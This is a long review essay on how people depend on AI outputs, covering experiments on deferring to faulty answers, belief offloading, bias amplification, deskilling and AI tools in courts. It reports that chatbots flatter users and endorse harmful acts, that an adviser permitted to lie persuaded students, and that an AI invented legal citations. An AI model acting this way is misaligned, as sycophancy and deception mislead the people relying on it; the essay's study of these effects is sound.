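When someone consulted the AI and got a faulty answer, Shaw and Nave classified the case by its outcome. They counted it as surrender if the person submitted the AI's answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. By this measure, 73.2 percent of cases were surrender and 19.7 percent were offloading. In the other 7.1 percent, the person rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

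The answers alone don't justify these labels. Someone who worked through the AI's explanation line by line and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while someone who dismissed it at a glance because she already knew the answer counts as having offloaded, though she delegated nothing. The measure also depends on both trust and skill at puzzles. Under time pressure, the offloading share fell to 6.2 percent, but much of the fall came from people who rejected the faulty answer and then failed to find the right one.

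Shaw and Nave make the larger claim that AI amounts to a third system of cognition. According to Wharton Executive Education, they regard it as being as influential today as intuition and deliberation. Nave conceded to Knowledge at Wharton that the proposal is "provocative to some degree". Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with the help of Claude, objects that it may only elaborate an existing framework. Shaw and Nave anticipate this objection by arguing that a chatbot generates reasoning, while a notebook only stores it. That difference is real, but it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a human tutor, who also generates reasoning.

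The experiments lack a comparison with human advice, in which some participants would get the same answers and explanations from a tutor. If those participants copied mistakes just as often, the copying would not be a good reason to call AI a system of cognition, because we wouldn't call a tutor one. In the study of physicians mentioned earlier, incorrect advice did about the same damage whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

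Shaw and Nave suggest that their third experiment can help distinguish surrender from a simple habit of deferring to AI. But if such a habit depends on how accurate people think the AI is, feedback should weaken it, and rejections of faulty advice did double when people got feedback. The same people also got money, so the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback separately. Participants answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, an AI adviser argued for the correct answer in all or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against an answer the student had got right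 and felt sure of. Among students who learned the correct answer after each discussion, 67 percent gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 21 percent to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This looks like ordinary trust. People started out trusting the adviser and became warier when they could see its mistakes, but had no reason to change when they couldn't.

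The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that people accept AI answers with minimal scrutiny. Some students had no discussion and saw only a line giving the AI assistant's answer. In the last round, 17 percent of them adopted it, compared with 42 percent of those who had a discussion. If students were deferring without thinking, they should have followed the bare answer almost as readily. They apparently noticed something about the quality of the arguments, although fluent text might also have lulled them. Students without feedback gave in more often when the AI argued for a true answer (81 percent, compared with 48 percent for a false one, in the first four rounds), while true answers had no such advantage when shown without arguments. However, people are most likely to ask a chatbot about questions they are unsure of, and in the final round of the first two experiments, when the students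 were unsure of their answers, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers, who were other participants. Over all rounds, people ended up with the answer the adviser argued for 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent with a human. A perfect record helped the AI considerably but made no significant difference for the humans. This could mean that people treat AI differently, but the AI's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't believe. Among people with a human adviser, those who thought it was an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who didn't. (In all these experiments the advisers had instructions to persuade, and the AI had permission to lie, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use.)

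Ordinary trust and persuasive explanations can account for all of these results, so the data don't require a new kind of cognition. "System 3" may still be a handy name for reasoning that people get from a machine.

### Three conditions for belief offloading

A person can copy the answer to a puzzle and forget it within the hour. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are concerned with answers that stay. They define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief, whether or not one means to, and they set three conditions for it:

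1. Dependence: the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
2. Commitment: the person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. Persistence: the belief goes on guiding the person's reasoning and actions, at later times and in other situations.

Their formal definition requires all three conditions, but they later write that the first two may be enough, and that persistence marks the point at which the belief has settled in. The stricter version seems more useful, because without the persistence requirement almost any advice someone acts on would qualify.

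Belief offloading and surrender can each occur without the other. If someone copies an AI's answer and then forgets it, they have surrendered but have not offloaded a lasting belief. Someone who examines an AI's argument closely, finds it convincing and acts on its conclusion for years meets all three conditions for offloading without having surrendered.

One of the paper's examples is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh image. He goes there, keeps going, and comes to see himself as part of a posh crowd, although he would have chosen the cheaper ALDI based on his own values. At first sight, this meets the conditions because the choice came from the chatbot, he acted on it, and it lasted.

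But it isn't obvious which belief he has offloaded. If it is "Waitrose is a good place to shop", then after ten visits he has his own evidence about the food and the prices, and the belief only began with the chatbot. If it is "I am the sort of person who shops at Waitrose", that was never in the chatbot's answers. Or he may just have formed a habit, which needs no belief beyond knowing where the shop is.

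Guingrich and colleagues contrast him with a second man, who asks for good prices and quality, learns from the chatbot that Waitrose is closer but more expensive, and chooses ALDI. They call this mere cognitive offloading, because he makes the decision himself. Yet he believes ALDI is cheaper because the chatbot told him so, and he acts on that belief. If he still shops there a year later, he too meets all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues mean to distinguish adopting a recommendation, as the first man did, from adopting only information, but none of the conditions includes this distinction.

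A textbook raises a similar problem. Suppose a student reads that antibiotics don't work against viruses. She believes it because of the book, she stops asking her doctor for antibiotics when she has a cold, and ten years later she tells her children the same. She has met every condition, but most people would call this a good education.

Guingrich and colleagues try to separate belief offloading from ordinary testimony by saying that an AI generates or frames a claim in a way the person would not have arrived at independently, rather than just passing on a belief held elsewhere. But a good textbook also frames things in ways students would not have thought of, and a chatbot that repeats the fact about antibiotics is passing on what doctors believe. The conditions therefore apply equally to successful learning and worrying dependence.

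It might help to add a fourth condition, that the person can't give reasons for the belief apart from its source and wouldn't notice if the reasons for it stopped holding. This would cover a student who has only memorised the sentence that antibiotics attack parts of bacteria that viruses lack, but not one who understands it. The condition would apply to books and chatbots alike, which seems right. The paper comes close to it when it distinguishes delegation, where a person has the AI collect arguments but decides for herself, from endorsing a claim mainly because the AI did.

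The paper's other example is more convincing. A user asks a chatbot to help word a message to a romantic partner about something the partner did. The chatbot helps, but also remarks that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. Because of this remark, the user starts an argument, and from then on reads the partner's actions as signs of disrespect. The belief here is easy to identify, and the user never asked for it. It could also spread. Guingrich and colleagues describe beliefs as a network in which a change to a central belief shifts those connected to it, so someone who concludes that a partner doesn't respect them may soon reinterpret years of small events.

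The paper offers concepts and research questions but no measurements, and the experiments on surrender don't supply them. Shaw and Nave randomly varied the AI's answers, so they have good evidence of dependence. Their evidence of commitment is thin, since participants did nothing with an answer except type it in. They have no evidence of persistence, because they measured everything within a single session. To test persistence, they would need to call people back after a month, take away the AI, and set both the old puzzles and new ones that invite the same mistake. The benefits official would be an even better subject. If he picked up a narrow reading of "good cause" from one AI draft in March, a researcher could check whether he still applied it in September to appeals that had never been put through the tool.

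## Effects of repeated use: agreement, amplified bias, lost skill and convergence

Most of the experiments described so far measured people once, soon after they saw an AI output. But an official who uses an AI tool at work may see its outputs every working day. Over months, he might grow surer of views that the tool keeps confirming, adopt its biases, or get worse at reading files without it. Officials across the agency might also come to think alike. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but little of it comes from studies that followed people for months.

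### Agreement

Models that learn from people's ratings can become sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorse what their users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average.

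When they clearly took a side, the models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A typical model apparently took a side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly endorsed about one in ten of the full set. The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did, is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human baseline for the Reddit posts is zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

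To test the effects of such agreement, the researchers had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot validated the user's actions and the other disapproved of them. People who got validation rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, and were much the same whether the researchers said the reply came from an AI or a person.

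Participants rated the validating chatbot's answers as higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. This preference could make the effect recur, because people who return to a chatbot that agrees with them will get more agreement.

The main doubt is about the comparison, which had no neutral group, so the gap could come from validation making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as agreement.) In the live conversations, nobody knew who had really been at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the disapproving chatbot may have been the misleading one.

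### Treating agreement as evidence

Suppose the benefits official thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a worker quit without good cause. He tells the chatbot so, and it agrees. If he treats it as an independent witness, he might assume that it would agree 80 percent of the time if he were right and 20 percent of the time if he were wrong. Bayes' rule then tells him how to update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if right / chance of agreement if wrong)

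new odds = (60/40) × (0.8/0.2) = 1.5 × 4 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86 percent. If he rephrases the question, gets the same agreement and counts it as independent evidence, his odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96 percent.

If the chatbot actually agrees 95 percent of the time when he is right and 80 percent when he is wrong, its agreement should raise his confidence only from 60 to 64 percent. Asking again adds little if the same tendency produces both answers. If the chatbot always agreed, his confidence should stay at 60 percent. A colleague who starts out 60 percent sure that the worker did have good cause could become 96 percent sure of it, using the same chatbot and the same file.

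Disagreement from such a chatbot is much more informative. It would disagree 5 percent of the time when he is right and 20 percent of the time when he is wrong, so one objection should lower his confidence from 60 percent to about 27 percent.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, generalise this argument to a model that supplies examples instead of a verdict. An honest source draws its examples from the world, so a user who updates by Bayes' rule will move towards the available hypothesis that best fits it, whereas a sycophantic source draws them from the hypothesis the user has just stated.

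In a hypothetical group of 100 users, everyone has seen the same first clue and gives rule A a 60 percent chance and rule B a 40 percent chance. Sixty tell the chatbot that the rule is A, and 40 tell it that the rule is B. The chatbot then shows each user examples that fit their guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief in A, taken over all such users and examples, stays at 60 percent, as it would without the chatbot. But if the chatbot keeps showing people examples that fit their first guess, about 60 end up nearly certain of A and 40 nearly certain of B. This happens even to users who are neither biased nor lazy, if they wrongly believe that the examples come from the world.

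The experiment used a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

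| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the default chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses. With a fifth version, which the researchers told to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8 percent found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the flattery. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their first guess was wrong.

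More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, but that can't explain much of the result, since about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule even if every dropout had failed. It is less certain that the default chatbot was sycophantic, because a model that ignored the user and continued the pattern from 2-4-6 to 8-10-12 would have confirmed "increases by two" just as well. The puzzle also took about five minutes and had nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about beliefs people have held for years.

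Chatbot memory could make agreement more persistent. Many chatbots can now keep notes on a user between conversations, so the user's opinion may already be in the model's context when a new conversation starts. An opinion in the prompt can be enough to change an answer. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 160 prompts on ten topics and found that the answers tended to follow the prompt's framing, even on factual topics. However, half of the prompts explicitly told the model to support or challenge the user's view, and a model that obeys such an instruction isn't necessarily sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested memory more directly, using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree more when they had this context, particularly as a memory profile. The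 study didn't measure whether the users' beliefs changed.

### Amplified bias

A sycophantic model repeats a person's own view back to them. A model can also learn a slight bias from one group of people, amplify it and pass it on to another group. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this in three steps.

First, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Next, the researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgements. It classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad. Finally, 50 new people judged sets of faces, saw the model's answer after each one and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias using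 only the first answers, which people gave before seeing the model's. These were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before people began working with the model, 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with it and 61.4 percent in the last.

The model enlarged the bias because the human judgements were noisy as well as biased. People classified only 63 percent of the sets correctly. When labels are hard to predict from the faces, a model can improve its score by guessing the more common label. The researchers checked this with two artificial sets of labels, each 53 percent "sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the model's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, it classified every set as "sad", the best available strategy because it is right 53 percent of the time.

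Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the model. A second group studied the first group's judgements and then chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and showed no significant increase in bias. Its members changed their answers in 11 percent of cases where the other person disagreed, while people working with the AI did so in 33 percent.

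Both the AI's more biased answers and participants' beliefs about AI contributed to this difference. When the researchers told participants that the human answers came from an AI, participants changed their minds in 32 percent of disagreements, and their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0 to 54.6 percent over the session. When the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from a person, the share also rose, from 50.5 to 55.3 percent.

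Repeated contact with an accurate AI improved people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. With an algorithm that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With one that answered about 25 points too high, people's estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points above the truth. Both effects grew over time in follow-up experiments where people used only one algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was the same.

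The last experiment used the default output of a real image generator, Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 percent of the time before briefly viewing these images and 38 percent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. Participants may have taken the images as evidence of who holds such jobs, which would be a reasonable inference from a misleading sample.

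These experiments establish each step of the loop, but the researchers did not train a new model on the last group's more biased answers, so they haven't shown that the bias keeps growing with each cycle. Developers could prevent the first step by filtering their data or checking the labels. When the researchers trained the face model on correct labels, it was 96 percent accurate and had almost no bias. Glickman and Sharot also don't show how long the learned bias lasts once people stop using the AI.

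### Lost skill

Doctors who get used to AI help may do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

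The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI.

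A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI's arrival from the effects of other changes at the same time. One such change was Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

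With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI. If the software helps and the patients were comparable, the rate should have risen. The lower rate makes a change in patients or workload seem more likely, such as a group of patients with fewer adenomas, though a severe loss of skill could also explain it.

Chance may also have played a part. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall. Unusually good results are often partly luck, so more ordinary ones tend to follow (regression to the mean). This could explain why the best centres fell most, but it explains the overall decline only if the four centres together had an unusually good autumn. Similar centres that never adopted AI would have been a useful comparison, since the suspension of screening would have affected them too.

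Even a real decline could be interpreted in more than one way. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with reliable software may practise spotting growths less and attend more to other parts of the job, such as inspecting blind spots. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues' study doesn't show that the doctors got better at anything else, and in their reply they say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

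A later trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
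|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the trial showed no lasting harm or learning.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of attention that fades once doctors stop using AI would fit both results. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial has the same basic weakness as the Polish study, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no group without AI. By the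 last phase, the inexperienced doctors were nearly a year and a half further into the study, and ordinary practice during that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

Other evidence is mixed but somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better, but they studied only six doctors. Lasting loss of skill from AI in colonoscopy is a plausible risk, but there is no good evidence for it yet. Reading a benefits file is a different skill, and these studies can't show whether an official would lose it.

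### Convergence

If thousands of people take suggestions from the same few models, their work may become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and more enjoyable, so each writer had a reason to use the AI, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote alone.

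Whether AI assistance makes people's writing more alike depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, which is evidence that the writers had not started to think alike.

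A researcher who compares only people's texts can misjudge whether their beliefs have converged. Two officials could both accept the phrase "failed to explore reasonable alternatives" from a drafting tool, yet one could grant the appeal and the other refuse it. Two others could write very differently but have picked up the same narrow reading of "good cause".

The experiments on slanted writing assistants come closer to measuring belief, since they found that people's opinions moved towards the assistant's position. A shift in the average alone doesn't show convergence, because if everyone moves half a point to the left, they are as far apart as before. To show convergence, researchers would have to find that the spread of opinions had narrowed, ideally when people answer without the AI.

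Sycophancy could make people's beliefs diverge. In Batista and Griffiths' analysis, users who start with the same evidence become nearly certain of different rules, because the chatbot confirms whatever each of them guessed. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with agreeable AI made people's attitudes more extreme. So the same chatbot could make people write more alike while dividing their opinions. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people tell the chatbot what they think before they ask.

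When judgements do converge, it may be because people have learned from an accurate AI and are more often right, but they may also share the AI's mistakes. Suppose a hospital averages several pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample, so that individual errors cancel out. In the pathology experiment, people gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44. At that weight, if all the pathologists see an AI estimate that is 20 points too high, each answer rises by about 9 points. The average also rises by about 9 points, however many pathologists the hospital asks.

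## Judges, lawyers, officials and recruiters

Judges, officials and recruiters often don't find out that they made a mistake, whereas a doctor who misses a tumour may find out when the patient falls ill. A benefits official hears no more from a worker who gives up after a wrong refusal, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. No later event shows a judge whether a burglar should have got 14 months or 18.

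Even when there is a fact to discover, it may emerge after only one kind of decision. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants before trial and jails the other 30. She will learn which of the 70 failed to return to court, but not which of the 30 would have returned. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), calls this the selective label problem. Researchers face the same gap, as they did in the Wisconsin bail trial. The judge can see her mistakes only among the defendants she released, so she may become stricter with experience even if she is already too strict.

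Researchers who can't count errors can still look for an AI output's influence on decisions. The simplest kind is a changed outcome, such as more refused appeals. An output can also change the reasons for a decision without changing its outcome. For example, an official might have refused a worker unemployment benefits because he thought she never asked to stay on the day shift, but after reading an AI draft he writes that a shift change is never good cause to quit. She loses either way, but the second reason could also count against the next worker who quits over a shift change.

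A third possibility is that decision-makers become more alike. If one official grants 70 percent of appeals, a colleague grants 30 percent, and a tool moves both to 50 percent, the average stays the same but at least a fifth of the outcomes change. The result of an appeal then depends less on which official gets the file, which is fairer, but any mistake in the tool affects both officials' cases.

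### Risk scores in criminal courts

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Most scores simply add up points for facts such as age and criminal history. The tools that US courts use before trial are moderately accurate. In the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the tools score a defendant who went on to offend or miss court higher than one who did neither about 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

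Judges often depart from these scores. In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the tool's recommendations had little effect on the judge's decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no significant effect on error rates.

A meta-analysis of 22 non-randomised studies found that risk tools were associated with a small reduction in detention and imprisonment. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduction was no longer statistically significant once the meta-analysis excluded studies with a risk of bias.

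The averages leave out some differences between places. Virginia gave its judges a score meant to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac, whose study both papers describe, found that the scores affected individual sentences, but the overall incarceration rate did not fall and the scores' influence faded over time. In Travis County, Texas, by contrast, Sloan and colleagues found that judges detained fewer people before trial after the county introduced a risk tool. In a randomised trial in Polk County, Iowa, a tool led to both more releases without payment and more high bonds, so measuring only average severity could have missed much of the change.

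In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode its scores. The judges who did better and those who did worse both used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the first group chose relevant information. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will offend or miss court.

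Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on risk scores or treat them as mental shortcuts. This seems fair for the tools they cover, but it doesn't mean that judges weigh everything carefully. The same review cites an older study of judges who claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another study, a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. Risk scores may have little influence because judges already use other shortcuts that they prefer.

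Judges can make worse decisions when they ignore a good score. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a more advanced algorithm than most courts use, and estimated that it could reduce pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges in their data released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. These estimates come from simulations, and judges given such a tool might override it as they override the others.

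### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

A chatbot can help a judge with nearly every part of a case, whereas a risk score provides only one number. Pakistan's courts have an obvious use for such help, because the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a chatbot in a field experiment with Pakistan's judiciary. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 judgements and statutes and cites the passages it uses.

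The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Assistant | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures and practical work on using JudgeGPT and checking its answers |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The groups are unequal because the national judicial academy wanted more judges to get the assistant with targeted training.

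The type of training had a large effect on how much judges used JudgeGPT. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The control group had no access to JudgeGPT, but 55 percent of its members described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges had found for themselves, rather than with work done without AI.

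Courts also resolved more cases. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received the assistant and targeted training in the first wave. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this level of exposure led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, a 6.3 percent increase over the average district's total. They compared districts before and after the rollout because court statistics don't list individual judges.

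The estimate looks too large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each must have resolved about 32 percent more cases, although judges with targeted training logged in only about three times every two weeks. Perhaps one session was enough to produce a template for many orders, or colleagues copied the new methods. But something else may have changed in the districts with more trained judges. The result held up when the researchers left out each region in turn and when they compared it with results from randomly reshuffled assignments. However, they had only one year of court data after the rollout began.

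### Did the judgements get better or worse?

The extra speed didn't lead to more appeals. With greater exposure, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent of the average rate. This is weak evidence about the quality of decisions, because whether people appeal depends on their money and will to continue, not just on whether the decision was wrong. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but they take years.

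Mehmood and colleagues also collected about 4,000 judgements that participants had written before and after the intervention. They used a GPT model to compare each judge's earlier and later judgements for clarity, use of facts and legal reasoning. The model rated the later one better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample. Together, they agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time, close to the 73.0 percent rate at which they agreed with each other.

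There is reason for caution because the judges submitted the judgements themselves as part of the course, and may have picked ones they were proud of. A GPT model might also give higher ratings to writing that another GPT model has polished. The check by human lawyers only partly addresses this concern, since their assessments differed from the model's in nearly three cases out of ten.

In nearly 60 percent of the prompts in the chat logs, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the assistant to write, edit or format something whose content they had already settled. In another fifth, they delegated part of the substance by asking what the right decision was, or by requesting reasoning or a whole order without giving much input.

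Targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented law. Mehmood and colleagues think the first two uses are more likely to leave the judge in control. That is convincing for improving text but less so for summaries, because a judge who asks for a summary of the evidence gives up some control over which evidence she considers, and may not notice.

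The trial can't show whether the assistant changed who won. The researchers know that judges asked it for decisions, but not whether they adopted its answers or would have reached the same result alone. They found no increase in biased language about women or religion, but a neutrally worded judgement can still favour the wrong side. To find out, researchers would need to have several judges decide the same cases, some with the assistant and some without, and compare the outcomes and reasons.

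### Research that doesn't count as deciding

US federal judges mostly describe a limited role for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 judges, of whom 112 responded. Of those, 61.6 percent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30 percent.

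Very few judges said AI played a part in their decisions. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 4.5 percent (about five judges) used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8 percent (about two) used it to "make decisions". Judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit how they use it.

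These answers may also understate AI's influence, because a judge can be influenced without regarding AI as part of the decision. A search tool that finds six precedents and misses a seventh narrows what she considers. Judges may also read AI output without knowing it. One said of staff, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI."

Another judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. A clerk can catch a fake case by looking it up, but it is harder to notice a real case that the AI left out, and this clerk's best protection was that she had already done the research herself.

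### Helping lawyers read

AI can also help legal readers without suggesting a conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues asked 206 law students to find relevant passages in legal complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and judge the complaints' quality. The students got a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both, or neither.

Highlighting cut the time they needed by about 30 percent, with no loss on any of the researchers' measures of quality. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both worked faster than those with no help, but not as fast as those with highlighting alone, so the summary seems to have got in the way. (Two of the researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and the team tested a model already in commercial use.)

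One explanation is that highlighting directs a reader to the evidence, while a one-sentence summary leaves her to find it. Highlighting also keeps the surrounding text in view, so she can easily check whether a marked passage means what it seems to. But highlighting could lead people to skip unmarked passages, as the mammogram readers overlooked cancers that their software hadn't marked. The students' work showed no sign of this, but a complaint whose most important fact was in an unmarked paragraph would be a harder test.

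These results don't show how lawyers respond to AI drafts. A draft already contains a conclusion and an argument for it, so a lawyer editing it has to notice any flaws in a position she didn't choose.

### Officials who follow advice selectively

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public servants who deal directly with citizens about how they use algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement, while some avoided it and few deferred to it. Interviews can't establish how much the tools influence officials, because people can be unaware of an influence, as most of the writers who used one-sided assistants were.

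When people combine a tool's output with their own judgement, they may bring prejudice into the decision. In two experiments, researchers showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to a human expert's. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

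A fair tool can lead to unfair decisions if the person using it accepts its output more readily for one group than for another. For example, a tool might flag 20 of every 100 teachers as poor performers in both the majority and the minority, with half the flags in each group wrong. If a school official accepts 60 percent of the flags for majority teachers and 90 percent for minority teachers, and is equally good at spotting wrong flags in both groups, he will wrongly penalise 6 of every 100 majority teachers and 9 of every 100 minority teachers. An audit of the tool would find no difference between the groups, because the difference comes from how often the official accepts its flags.

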